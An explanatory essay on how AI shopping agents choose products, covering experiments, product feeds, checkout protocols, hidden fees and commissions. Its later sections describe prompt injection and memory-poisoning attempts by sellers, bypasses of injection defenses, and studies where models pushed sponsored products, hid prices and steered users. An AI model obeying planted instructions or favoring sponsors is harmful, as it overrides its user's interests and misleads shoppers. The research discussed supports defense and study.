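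The switch from Canva to Adobe when a user wants professional-level output makes more sense. Agents put Adobe on the top list much more often even when the user just mentioned team templates. A professional designer and someone making a birthday invitation need different tools, so here the agents probably served both better by changing their answer.

The seller matters as well as the product. When two retailers offered the same item at the same price, agents chose the one with the better return policy in 86% of tests, EconoTimes reported. In 275 comparisons between a cheaper seller and a more trusted one, they recommended the trusted seller 72% of the time.

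With 275 comparisons, chance could move the 72% figure by about five percentage points either way. The larger problem is that the figure depends on which discounts the researchers tested. Discounts below 10% didn't change the agents' choice, and agents avoided the cheaper seller when the discount exceeded 50%, so the cheaper seller could win mainly at discounts between 10% and 50%. If most of the comparisons had used a 5% discount, the trusted seller would have won almost all of them.

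The two thresholds are more useful to a seller than the average. They suggest that a trusted name is worth at least 10% of the price, and that an unknown shop can hurt itself by charging too little. It makes sense for agents to avoid unknown shops with very low prices, since $150 headphones on sale for $60 may well be counterfeit.

### Who wrote the prompts

a16z and The Prompting Company chose the questions, and at least one concerned a company in a16z's own portfolio. Of the two prompts that Moore and Moore quote at the start of their article, one asks whether to edit a video with Adobe or Descript. The Prompting Company's customers include Vercel, Cloudflare and Exa, whose products agents can choose for software projects. Outsiders would need all 1,270 prompts to check whether the questions favored any of these companies.

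The published examples also probably aren't typical. With so many prompts, agents' preference for a few products was bound to change a lot with the wording, and those cases make the best illustrations. The hair styler result shows that a single detail can reverse a choice, but not how often this happens.

The percentages have no error bars, and the large number of runs makes them look more precise than they are. Asking the same question nine times helps estimate the answer to that question, but gives very little information about others. For a claim about shopping in general, the number of different products and requests therefore matters more than the total of 11,307 runs. That total also includes only completed runs, so the results under-represent any shops or products where some agents failed more often.

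User memory could also have affected the results. If the researchers didn't clear the memory between runs, an agent that checks its memory first might answer a question about hair stylers differently after fifty questions about cheap electronics.

The test mostly measured recommendations, which don't always lead to purchases. The product may be out of stock, the shop may block the agent, or the user may refuse. This matters less for comparing Shark with Dyson than for predicting sales.

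The test also compared real products that differ in many ways. Dyson and Shark have different prices, weights, reviews and reputations, so Dyson can't work out from Shark's 91% win how far it would need to cut its price. Working that out requires an experiment that changes each factor separately.

### Eight listings on a mock shop

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shopping site to study how AI agents choose products. For each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, they showed an agent eight real Amazon listings in two rows of four. The agent received a screenshot and a general instruction to choose a good product for a typical person. It explained its reasoning and put one item in the cart.

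For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. In each version, they shuffled the products' positions, varied their prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly added labels such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick", a badge the shop uses to endorse a product. Because they assigned the badge at random, better products were no more likely to have it, so if products with the badge sold more, the badge was the reason.

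They then fitted a standard model of choice, the conditional logit. It gives every product a score, U, which adds up the effects of its position, labels, price, rating and reviews, along with a fixed amount for the product itself. The probability of choosing product j is

P(j) = exp(U_j) / [exp(U_1) + exp(U_2) + … + exp(U_8)]

Adding x to a product's score multiplies its odds of being selected by exp(x). For GPT-4.1, an Overall Pick badge adds 0.802 to the score, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2. The badge would raise a product's chance of selection from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to about 20% (odds of 2.2 to 9).

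The table shows how each change affects a product that starts with a 10% chance of being chosen. Allouah and colleagues report the figures for the labels and ratings, and the others follow from their estimates.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
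| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Top row instead of bottom | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

All three models preferred cheaper, better-rated and more-reviewed products. Their sensitivity to price was close to what earlier research has found for people. But cutting a product's price by 10% raised its chance of being chosen less than adding 0.1 stars to its rating did, and much less than the shop's endorsement did. With GPT-4.1, a product whose rating rose by 0.1 stars could cost 67% more and still be chosen as often as before.

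Position is harder to justify as a reason for choosing a product, because moving a product up the page doesn't make it better. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top raised its chance of being chosen about as much as halving its price. GPT-4.1 favored the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two in the middle, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth, so no single spot on the page was best for all three.

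The "Sponsored" label slightly reduced a product's chances of being chosen, but advertising can still help if it buys a place in the top row. With Claude Sonnet 4, that position raises a product's chances far more than the label lowers them. A label warning that only a few items were left had little effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 and made Gemini 2.5 Flash somewhat less likely to choose the product.

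Telling the agents to ignore position didn't help much, and neither did replacing the page with a plain text list of product data, as a connector might supply. With the list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favored the first item, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the third. So the preference for certain positions can't come only from how the models read screenshots, and shops won't get rid of it by giving agents a data feed.

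### Missing a small discount

Some of the tests had a right answer. In one, eight listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper. When the discount was 1%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the cheaper item in more than 63% of trials, and GPT-4o missed it in about 25%. Random guessing would miss it 87.5% of the time. Even GPT-4.1, a newer model, failed about 9% of the time when the price difference was small. The models made far fewer mistakes when the discount was 10%.

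Claude Sonnet 4 also failed to choose the product rated 0.1 stars higher in 28.7% of trials, and GPT-4.1 in about 15%. This is compatible with the large effect of 0.1 stars in the main experiment, because an effect can be strong on average and still leave the agent picking something else fairly often.

The newest models almost never failed to follow explicit instructions, such as a budget, color or brand. A shopper who cares about price can therefore address the missed discounts by telling the agent to prioritize it. When the researchers did this, agents became much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the Overall Pick badge, although they still somewhat favored products in certain positions.

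### Rewriting one product's description

Allouah and colleagues also tested whether sellers could use an agent's habits to their advantage. They first ran 200 trials in each category to see how often an agent chose each product. Then they picked one product at random from those that had made any sales, and gave a second AI model the page, the product's features and every competitor's share of the sales. They asked this model to rewrite the product's description to appeal to the buying agent without inventing features, then repeated the 200 trials with the new description and the same shuffled positions.

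After the rewrite, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 points with GPT-4.1. The gain with Claude Sonnet 4 is only just statistically significant. Results varied widely across the 24 combinations of category and model. The rewrite made no significant difference in 18 of them, while the other six had gains of 9 to 23.6 points. The largest gain was for an iPhone cover sold to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

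A seller can therefore reasonably try a rewrite, since it costs very little, but shouldn't expect it to work most of the time. The experiment also changed only one of the eight descriptions in each category. If every seller rewrote its page, they couldn't all gain, because the eight products' shares always add up to 100%.

### Newer models and the price of a slogan

Results like these can go out of date quickly. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from preferring the bottom row to preferring the top. A seller that had paid for a spot in the bottom row could have lost much of the benefit as soon as the model changed, even if the page stayed the same.

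The direction of the main effects has held up better. The study appeared in the proceedings of the 2026 ACM Web Conference, according to the reference list of *Agentic Commerce World* (2026). In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a poster on an updated version of the study, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues cover Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. These models still differed in which positions they favored, avoided sponsored listings and preferred products the shop endorsed. Rewriting a product's description could still raise its sales. These models are also about a year old, so the pattern is a safer guide than any of the percentages.

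A different research group, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026), reached a similar conclusion in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*. In their consumer-choice experiments, agents' decisions shifted substantially and predictably. The paper calls agents "strongly biased choosers", even though they don't have the limits on attention and memory that explain many human biases.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much a sales claim is worth in money in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They showed a model two pairs of headphones or two coffee machines that matched on price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence, such as "Recommended by audio experts", to one of them. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26%, until the model chose it only half the time. If this happened at a 12% premium, the sentence was worth 12% of the price.

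In 113,472 trials with seven models, six claims looked equally persuasive when prices were equal, as each led the models to choose the product at least 95% of the time. But the claims were worth anywhere from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price, and the weakest made little difference unless prices were nearly equal.

In a16z's return policy tests, agents chose the better policy 86% of the time, but the prices were the same, so the result doesn't show whether the policy was worth 2% of the price or 20%. A shop would need to know that to decide whether to offer free returns. The comparison between trusted and cheaper sellers is more informative because the prices differed.

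One of the more valuable sentences was "9 out of 10 buyers keep it". A seller could charge considerably more for a product with that description than for one described with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", although the two mean the same thing. A warning that only a few were left in stock also helped a product get chosen when prices were equal, which it did not do in the experiment by Allouah and colleagues. The difference may come from the setup, because almost any added sentence gives the model a reason to choose between two otherwise identical products, whereas a page of eight different products offers plenty of other reasons.

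Buecheler and colleagues also found that models tend to choose the first option they see. This can be hard to notice. If the researchers list each of two products first in half the trials, a model that always picks the first one will choose each product 50% of the time and appear to have no preference. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, relied so heavily on position that the researchers left it out of their comparisons between models.

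Most of the models tested were old by October 2026, and the instructions allowed only a one-word answer. An agent that can read reviews and compare specifications at length may be harder to sway with a slogan. However, the strongest claims about best-sellers still swayed Jev, a model built to output the probability of each choice instead of text, though most of the sentences had little effect on it.

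### Where the experiments and the a16z test agree

The controlled experiments support Moore and Moore's claim that price and reviews drive the choice, although position and the shop's endorsement can matter more than either. They also support the advice to compete on specific needs, because agents follow explicit instructions well and a user who states a need can override the default pick. In the results on small discounts, agents pass up the lower price for different reasons. Ignoring a 5% discount from an unfamiliar seller can be good judgment, but overlooking a cheaper copy of the same item is a mistake.

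Moore and Moore emphasize how often agents pick the same product, while Allouah and colleagues emphasize how their picks differ. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, chose one Fitbit watch in 45% of trials, while the other two models chose it in only about 25%. These results are compatible, because two agents that agree on about 35% of requests share far more picks than chance would produce and still disagree most of the time. Both studies also found that agents never chose some well-known products, such as the Amazon Basics stapler in Allouah and colleagues' study and Adobe for general design work in a16z's.

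The mock shop differs most from Muse in the search. Every model in the mock shop saw the same eight products, so the experiment didn't test how a product gets onto the page. Muse first has to draw up its own list, usually from Meta's catalogue. The text-only version of the mock shop is probably the closest match to this step, and the order of the list still affected the choice there. If order also affects how Muse chooses among its 50 catalogue options, the order in which Meta's catalogue returns them could matter as much to a headphone maker as its price. Checking Muse's logs for how often the chosen product came from near the top of the list could settle this.

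## Whether findable data and clear prices win the sale

A headphone maker controls much of the information an agent finds about its product, though it can't decide how Meta's catalogue orders its results. Moore and Moore organize their second article around five takeaways for sellers, and the first two concern this product information.

The first is "Lean into use cases where you 'spike'", meaning needs that the product meets unusually well. Becoming the default pick for everyone is hard, so they advise a seller to prove that its product is the best one for a particular use or kind of customer. This fits the way agents search. A request for headphones that are comfortable with glasses should produce a narrower web search than a request for headphones, so fewer pages compete to be among the three or so that Muse opens. But fewer shoppers have that need, and the agent has to know when one does.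 The advice does little for a maker of decent headphones with no particular strength.

The second takeaway is to optimize the product page "for agent crawlers, not just human eyeballs". Agents visited product pages more often than ordinary chatbots did, according to EconoTimes, so it helps to list prices, features and restrictions there.

EconoTimes' account of the rest of the article covers return terms, trusted sellers, differences between agents at Amazon's checkout, and marketplaces' share of spending. A small seller could reasonably decide to state its return policy, try an order with each agent to see which ones get stuck, and keep its marketplace listings even if it would rather sell directly.

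### What makes a product easy to find

Agents that search a catalogue depend on product feeds. OpenAI's *Product feed schema* specifies one row per item, with a separate row for each color or size. The eleven required fields are the item's ID, title, description, web address, brand, seller, image, stock status and price, plus the seller's country and the countries it sells to.

Those eleven fields are enough to list a pair of headphones but not to match them to a buyer with specific requirements. The optional fields hold more of the information an agent needs to make that match, including weight, dimensions, material, shipping charge, average rating, number of reviews and return terms.

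Leaving an optional field empty can hurt the seller. An empty shipping field means the charge is unknown, so a shop that ships for free needs to enter a zero. A separate field records whether the shop accepts returns, so a link to its return policy isn't enough. If a seller leaves out the condition of a used product, OpenAI may treat it as new, which could mislead buyers. Feeds also need regular updates. A seller can't schedule the end of a sale in advance, so ChatGPT may keep showing the sale price if the seller forgets to send the new one.

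Agents that use the web need the same facts on the product page. A shop can add them as structured data, a block of labeled facts in the page's code that visitors don't see. Most shops use the vocabulary from Schema.org, a project that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo started in 2011 for search engines. It has labels for a product's price, stock, rating and return policy, which show whether "30" is a price in dollars or a number of days.

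Many pages arrive almost empty and then run JavaScript, a programming language for web pages, to fill in details such as the price. An agent that uses a full browser sees the finished page, but one that only downloads the page's text may find no price. PPC Land's *AI agents can't read pricing on a third of top B2B sites* covers a study by the company Siteline, in which agents from Anthropic and OpenAI didn't run JavaScript, while Google's did.

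About 30% of Siteline's runs hit at least one error when the agent tried to fetch or search a site, according to Search Engine Journal. Most retries worked, but in 5% of runs the agent gave up on the company's own site and used other sources. When an agent was denied access, 58% of the content it used came from third parties, compared with 12% in runs without errors. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and sites that block agents may differ in other ways. But an agent blocked from a shop's site can still describe the shop's products, and may rely on a two-year-old review to do so.

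A readable page can also be cheap for an agent to use. One agent read all four pricing plans of Linear, a project management software company, in one fetch that cost about $0.11.

### One pair of headphones, before and after

Suppose a company makes headphones that are unusually comfortable for people who wear glasses. The table shows how it might rewrite an ordinary product page.

| Detail | Before | After |
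|---|---|---|
| Title | "Hear nothing but the music" | Wireless over-ear noise-canceling headphones, black |
| Comfort | "You'll forget you're wearing them" | 210 grams, with soft pads shaped to leave room for glasses |
| Price | "From $129", filled in by JavaScript | $139 for the black pair, in the page's text |
| Shipping | Shown at checkout | Free in the United States |
| Restriction | On page 14 of the manual | Noise canceling doesn't work with a cable |
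| Returns | "Easy returns" | Accepted for 30 days, buyer pays the postage |

The Muse user who wears glasses finds tight headphones painful. Her agent can now match that stored preference to a specific feature, whereas the old slogan about comfort could describe almost any pair.

OpenAI's feed has fields for weight, price and the length of the return period, but not for room around glasses or the missing wired mode. The company would have to put those in the description, which OpenAI suggests limiting to 5,000 characters.

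The company will lose some sales if it states the restriction, such as sales to people who want to plug the headphones into an airplane seat. Many of those customers would have returned them anyway. The choice is harder for a seller whose product has a drawback that buyers rarely notice until the return period is over.

There is less evidence on how much a rewrite like this raises sales. The a16z test compared different products, not the same page before and after a change. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, most rewritten descriptions made no significant difference. But the agents could already read every listing, so the experiment probably understates the benefit of fixing a page that an agent can't read.

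### What the checkout protocols require

A seller also needs a checkout that software can operate if agents are to place orders without using its web pages. OpenAI and Stripe's standard for this is the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Its *Getting started for Sellers* has each seller set up five web addresses where agents can send requests, such as to create or complete a checkout. The seller still calculates discounts, taxes and shipping and tracks stock.

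According to the Agentic Commerce Protocol website, the seller must return the current contents of the cart, the totals and the delivery options every time the agent sends a request. OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* also requires the seller to return any errors the customer should see.

Google and Shopify's equivalent, the Universal Commerce Protocol, uses broadly similar information. A shop publishes a file listing what agents can do there, such as check out or track an order, and Shopify handles much of the technical work for its merchants. To start a checkout at a Shopify store, an agent must send the currency, the quantity and the ID of the product variant, according to Shopify's developer documentation. A merchant therefore needs separate records for the black headphones and the white ones.

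Supporting a protocol makes an order easier to complete but doesn't make the product a better choice. Good data also isn't the only way to be noticed. Shopify's documentation mentions commissions on "promoted placements", which suggests that merchants can pay for visibility in its catalogue.

### One seller at $100, another at $85 plus fees

Moore and Moore's advice to state prices clearly works best if agents compare the total the customer will pay. Suppose two equally trusted shops sell the same headphones. Shop A charges $100 in total. Shop B advertises $85 but adds $20 in compulsory fees at checkout.

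| | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised price | $100 | $85 |
| Compulsory fees | $0 | $20 |
| Total | $100 | $105 |
| Rank if the agent reads only the advertised price | 2 | 1 |
| Rank if the agent reaches both checkouts | 1 | 2 |

An agent that reads only the advertised price calculates a $15 saving, but its user pays $5 more. Leaving the fees out of the advertised price could also help Shop B if it were the less trusted seller. In the a16z tests, agents never switched to a less trusted seller for a discount below 10%, and Shop B appears to offer 15%.

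Hiding the fees is more profitable if enough agents don't check the total. Suppose each pair costs either shop $90 to supply, and 100 shoppers send out agents that buy from whichever shop looks cheaper. If Shop B also charged $100 with no hidden fees, the shops would split the orders and Shop B would make 50 × $10 = $500. If it hides the fees, it makes $15 on each order but sells only to agents that don't check the total. With 34 such agents, it makes 34 × $15 = $510, so hiding the fees is more profitable even if the other 66 agents check.

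Shop B's better honest option is to charge $99 in full and win all 100 orders, for a profit of $900. Hiding the fees would earn more only if more than 60 agents failed to check. But Shop A could respond by charging $98, and the two shops might keep cutting prices until neither made much money. Hiding fees would let Shop B avoid some of that competition, but in practice the shop would also lose some orders, since a shopper who expected to pay $85 may refuse to approve $105.

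Few agents probably compare totals at present. Muse looks at about three product pages when it browses, and reaching a checkout often requires logging in. An agent that finds the headphones listed at $85 also has little reason to visit the checkout of a shop that charges $100. The user may see the $105 total before she approves it, but she won't see that the other shop would have charged her $100.

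Product feeds don't fully solve this. The price field in OpenAI's schema holds the item's regular price, and the schema has no field for other compulsory fees. It seems to have had one before, because Lengow, which makes software for managing product feeds, lists "applicable_taxes_fees" among the fields removed from the specification. commercetools' *Implement the OpenAI module* says ChatGPT ranks merchants partly by total price. But if Shop B enters $85 and no shipping charge, ChatGPT can't calculate the $105 from the feed alone. The honest course would be for Shop B to include the fees in its price, but it would then lose its advantage over Shop A.

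The checkout protocols make hidden fees easier to catch because the seller has to return a total with every response. An agent could open a checkout with both shops, compare $100 with $105 and cancel the more expensive order. This takes a few extra requests and no form-filling. As more shops adopt these protocols, hiding fees should become less profitable, provided that agent makers program their agents to compare totals before choosing.

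### Why easy comparison can lead to hidden costs

Retailers had a similar problem long before AI agents. Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison (2009), in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, studied Pricewatch, a website that let shoppers compare retailers' prices for computer parts. They used sales records from a retailer of memory modules in 2000 and 2001. For its most basic modules, raising the price by 1% cut sales by about a quarter.

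It is very hard to make money on a product like that, so retailers looked for ways to make comparison less useful. Some listed a low price and charged a lot for shipping, until Pricewatch limited the shipping fee. Others advertised a cheap, basic module to attract visitors, then tried to sell them a better one at a higher markup. Ellison and Ellison found that a low price on the basic module increased sales of the better ones.

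AI agents could also push sellers to hide fees. The more carefully agents compare advertised prices, the more a shop gains by moving part of its price into fees left out of the advertised one. An agent maker could respond as Pricewatch did, by ranking offers on total price and dropping sellers that hide fees.

Selling extras to an agent should be harder, because an agent with clear instructions to buy a basic module has no reason to choose a better one. That would hurt the companies Tunguz describes, whose advertising and add-ons bring in at least as much as their entire operating profit. Clear prices help a seller whose total is low, but one that makes its profit on extended warranties may be better off ignoring the advice to offer them.

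### Rules on showing the total price

In travel, where agents spend the most, the law already limits hidden fees. The US Federal Trade Commission's Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees took effect in May 2025 and covers hotels, other short-term lodging and tickets for live events. A hotel that charges $85 a night and a mandatory $20 resort fee has to advertise the room at $105. The advertised price can leave out government charges, shipping and optional extras, but the business must show the final amount before asking for payment.

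Airlines have had a similar obligation for longer. A US Department of Transportation rule from 2012 made them include mandatory taxes and fees in advertised fares, and a European Union regulation adopted in 2008 requires the same for flights from EU airports. An agent that compares only advertised prices should therefore make fewer mistakes with hotels and flights than with headphones. It can still miss optional costs, such as the fee for a checked bag. A fare that excludes the bag looks cheaper than one that includes it, so the agent has to account for whether its user will check one.

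Rules for ordinary shopping vary more. A California law in force since July 2024 requires the advertised price of most goods and services to include compulsory fees, but lets sellers add taxes and actual shipping costs later. Britain has had broader rules against hidden compulsory charges since April 2025. If Shop B's $20 were a "handling fee", leaving it out of the advertised price would probably break the California law. If it were the real cost of postage, Shop B could charge it separately, and an agent would still need to add it to the price.

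These rules were made for people who read advertisements, and it is less clear how they apply to a price in a feed that only software reads. Shop B would still have a hard time arguing that it hadn't offered the headphones for $85.

### Winning by persuasion

A seller might also try to influence the agent by how it describes its product. The best-known early research on this is *GEO* (2023), by Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, which introduced the term "generative engine optimization". They collected 10,000 search queries and had GPT-3.5 answer each one using the top five Google results. Then they changed the text of a source and measured how much of the answer drew on it, giving more weight to material near the beginning of the answer.

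Adding quotations, statistics or citations increased this measure by roughly 30% to 40%. Repeating keywords, an old SEO trick, didn't help. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-3.5 is long out of date and the experiment measured how much space a page got in an answer, not whether it led to a sale.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market in which AI agents acted for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searched for a restaurant or a home repair service, exchanged messages with several businesses, received offers and paid for one. The researchers then gave some businesses dishonest ways to attract customers, including fake credentials, false claims of popularity and prompt injection, which is text that tries to give the customer's agent new instructions.

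The results depended heavily on the model. None of the tactics changed the choices of agents running on Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted all but the strongest prompt injection. Prompt injection led agents running on GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send every payment to the dishonest business. False credentials and popularity claims also won some extra business from the two smaller models.

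Honest businesses could also gain an advantage unrelated to quality. Agents tended to accept the first offer, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. The market was synthetic and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact numbers probably don't apply to Muse or Dots. But the result fits the preference for the first option that Buecheler and colleagues found in 2026.

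The models in their experiments could not check whether experts really recommended a pair of headphones, yet the strongest claim would let a seller charge about $21 more for a $100 pair. A dishonest seller could therefore get the benefit of a good reputation by typing a sentence, at least until customers complained or a regulator noticed.

Some companies have already tried planting instructions. In *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (2026), Microsoft's security researchers described websites whose "Summarize with AI" buttons also tried to make the visitor's AI assistant remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, they found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. They counted only attempts, so we don't know how often the assistants complied or whether anyone bought something as a result. But personal agents check their stored information about the user before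 they search, so one successful attempt could influence many later purchases.

### How well the defenses work

One defense is to mark all text from outside sources so the model can tell it apart from its user's instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines et al., 2024) reported that this reduced the success rate of attacks from more than 50% to less than 2%.

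That figure applies to attackers who don't adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses, including this one, with attacks designed for each, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. A headphone seller is unlikely to put that much effort into fooling one agent, but a company that sells manipulation as a service could develop an attack once and use it for hundreds of clients.

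Agent makers now combine several defenses. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) reports that attacks on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded 23.6% of the time in tests without protections and 11.2% with them. *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (2025) reports that by November 2025 the rate was about 1% against an attacker who could try repeatedly, after Anthropic had trained a newer model to resist such attacks and added better filters. Anthropic wrote that 1% was still a meaningful risk. An agent may open many pages for each purchase, and a seller can leave a planted instruction up at almost no expense.

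These defenses are meant to stop a page from giving the agent orders. They don't help much with an ordinary lie, such as a claim that a battery lasts 40 hours when it lasts 25, because the agent is supposed to use product descriptions. To catch the lie, it has to check the claim against independent reviews or tests, which takes longer and works only if someone has tested the product. False reviews can defeat that check.

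Shoppers can reduce their exposure by giving their agents specific instructions. In the mock shop, agents told to prioritize price were less influenced by the shop's badge. It would make sense to give an agent a maximum total, including shipping and fees, and to ask it to compare totals before choosing. The full price is harder to misstate than battery life, because the seller has to show it before charging the card.

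## Whom the agent works for and who answers for a bad purchase

A shopper who tells her agent to compare total prices trusts it to choose the lower one, even if the company that built it would earn more from the other. But that company may take money from the sellers competing for her order. Business-to-agent selling gives sellers more reason to exploit this conflict of interest, because a seller that can pay to influence an agent no longer has to persuade the shopper.

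### How agent makers earn money

Subscriptions create the least conflict of interest. The user pays a fixed fee, so the agent's maker earns the same whichever headphones she buys. The maker still has a reason to limit the agent's search, since opening thirty product pages costs more than opening three. But Instinct and Meta both want to keep their agents free for most people, so they are looking to get much of their revenue from sellers.

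Instinct's founder, Noah Shinn, plans to take a commission from merchants, as American Express does. According to Huxiu, he rejects advertising and paid recommendations because an agent that is smarter than its user and works for advertisers could become an extremely dangerous persuasion machine. The argument is good, but it also applies to commissions unless every merchant pays the same rate. American Express takes its cut after the cardholder has chosen the shop, but Instinct may choose the shop itself.

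Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). People who want better models or more usage will be able to subscribe. Meta usually builds a large audience before trying to make money from a product, but Mark Zuckerberg told investors on 21 October that it would move sooner this time, partly because agents cost so much to run (Sunny K S, *Meta's Muse AI*).

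He also expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's apps do, according to Bell (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*. In 2025 Meta took in about $200 billion from roughly 3.5 billion daily users, or about $57 each. If Meta charged sellers 8% of each sale, a Muse user would have to buy about $700 of goods a year through the agent to match that. The amount would be higher in the United States, where Meta earns several times the average per user.

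OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid one. The ads are labeled and appear below the answer, and OpenAI said they wouldn't influence the answer. Anthropic promised the same month to keep advertisements out of Claude. A labeled box under an answer is fairly easy to ignore, but an agent that shops in the background has no page to put the box on, so advertisers would probably pay to have the agent consider or choose their products.

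Meta can also benefit through its own product catalog. Muse users can complete a purchase inside the chat only if the product is in that catalog, according to *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026). Early evidence doesn't otherwise suggest that Muse favors the catalog. Profound, which sells software for tracking how AI agents treat brands, ran 50 prompts from one retail category through a single Muse account. On a typical prompt, the catalog returned about 60 products and the open web only four. Muse showed the user six products, usually four from the web and two from the catalog.

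The sample is small, and Meta's incentives have changed since. Profound says that on 25 September it extracted Muse's shopping instructions, which included saving the shopper money and filling the agent's top five places with well-known merchants. Zuckerberg described the fees almost a month later, so the instructions don't show how Muse will treat sellers that pay them.

### One seller pays 8%, the other pays nothing

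Suppose two equally good pairs of headphones cost $100 each. Seller A pays the agent's maker 8% of each sale, and Seller B pays nothing. The rate is plausible, since Ragsdale expects platforms to take 5% to 10%. The table shows the results for 1,000 orders, first at equal prices and then after Seller B cuts its price to $95.

| Prices | How the agent chooses | Maker earns | Users pay |
|---|---|---|---|
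| Both $100 | At random | $4,000 | $100,000 |
| Both $100 | Always Seller A | $8,000 | $100,000 |
| A $100, B $95 | The cheaper pair | $0 | $95,000 |
| A $100, B $95 | Always Seller A | $8,000 | $100,000 |

At equal prices, favoring Seller A doubles the maker's income and costs users nothing, so the maker could defend it as a harmless tiebreaker. But Seller B loses all 500 of its orders, and its obvious response is to pay 8% as well. Once both pay, neither gets extra orders for its money. A seller that needs to keep $100 from each sale then has to charge $108.70, so users end up paying the commission.

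After the price cut, the maker collects $8 by making each user overpay by $5. It risks losing customers who find out, but a user is unlikely to notice a cheaper pair that her agent never showed her.

A maker could avoid this by charging every seller the same 8% commission. It would still earn $12 on a $150 pair of headphones but only $8 on a $100 pair, and nothing if the agent told the user that her old ones just needed new ear pads.

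### What a disclosure would tell the user

A notice that the maker earns a commission would alert the user to its financial interest. If the notice included the rate, she could ask the agent for the best pair from a seller that pays no commission.

The user still couldn't tell whether the commission had changed the agent's choice. An agent that picks at random chooses Seller A half the time, and when it does, the user sees the same result as she would from an agent that always favors Seller A. She also wouldn't learn from the notice that the agent had dropped Seller B before drawing up a shortlist.

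A shopper can't detect steering from one order, but a regulator with access to the agent could test for it by switching the commission between two otherwise identical products and repeating the request many times. A neutral agent should choose the paying seller about half the time. Over 1,000 runs, chance would rarely move that share by more than three percentage points, so a result of 55% would be strong evidence of steering.

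### Tests with sponsored products

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models deployed by a company with sponsors, using requests in which the company's interest conflicted with the user's. Most of the models put the company first in many of these cases. In 83% of trials, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much. GPT-5.1 interrupted a purchase to bring up sponsored options in 94% of trials, and Qwen 3 Next hid prices in 24% of the comparisons that made the sponsor look bad.

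The researchers created these conflicts themselves, so the numbers don't measure how often Muse or ChatGPT steers real customers. But given these results, it is hard to argue that a model's training will protect the user if its maker decides to favor sponsors.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured how much a chatbot can steer people toward sponsored products. Their 2,012 participants each picked an e-book from a large catalog, using either a search engine or a chatbot. A randomly chosen fifth of the books were sponsored. People who used the search engine chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. With a chatbot that promoted the sponsored books, the share was 61.2%. Most participants didn't notice the steering, and adding a "Sponsored" label made no significant difference.

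That last result is discouraging for disclosure. The participants also made the final choice themselves, unlike someone who delegates the purchase. But an e-book is a low-stakes choice, and people might resist more if the chatbot were steering them to a $1,500 holiday.

By contrast, the agents in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop slightly penalized sponsored listings, but there the shop collected the advertising money and nobody had told the agents to favor the sponsors.

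### Would open payments keep agents loyal?

Ragsdale, a co-founder of Merit Systems according to the crypto news site ForkLog, made his case against advertising in March 2026. He expects websites to charge agents directly because agents don't get distracted by ads.

Open protocols would handle the payment. In the 1990s, the designers of the web reserved a message, numbered 402, for servers to request payment. Nobody had a practical way to pay one cent, because card companies charged fixed fees of tens of cents. Stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, now cost less than a cent to send. Coinbase's x402 protocol uses them to revive the 402 message, and Stripe and Tempo have a rival protocol called MPP. An agent can request data from any server, receive a price, pay it and get the data, without either side signing up with a platform.

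This could help keep agents loyal to their users. If every agent can buy from every seller, a user who suspects her agent of steering her purchases can switch to another without losing access to any shops. The agent's maker would find it harder to abuse her trust than if it had exclusive deals with the shops she likes.

But as Ragsdale describes them, the protocols cover only how the agent sends money and how the merchant knows the agent has paid. They don't affect which seller the agent picks. Seller A could accept payment through x402 and still send 8% to the agent's maker, and every number in the table would stay the same.

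Agents also have to find sellers before they can pay them, which Ragsdale calls the remaining problem. His answer is AgentCash, which combines payment with a directory where merchants can register and reach more than 2,000 agents. If a directory like this became popular, its owner could sell the top listings. That is roughly what happened on the web, where open protocols beat AOL and Google then built its advertising business on top of them.

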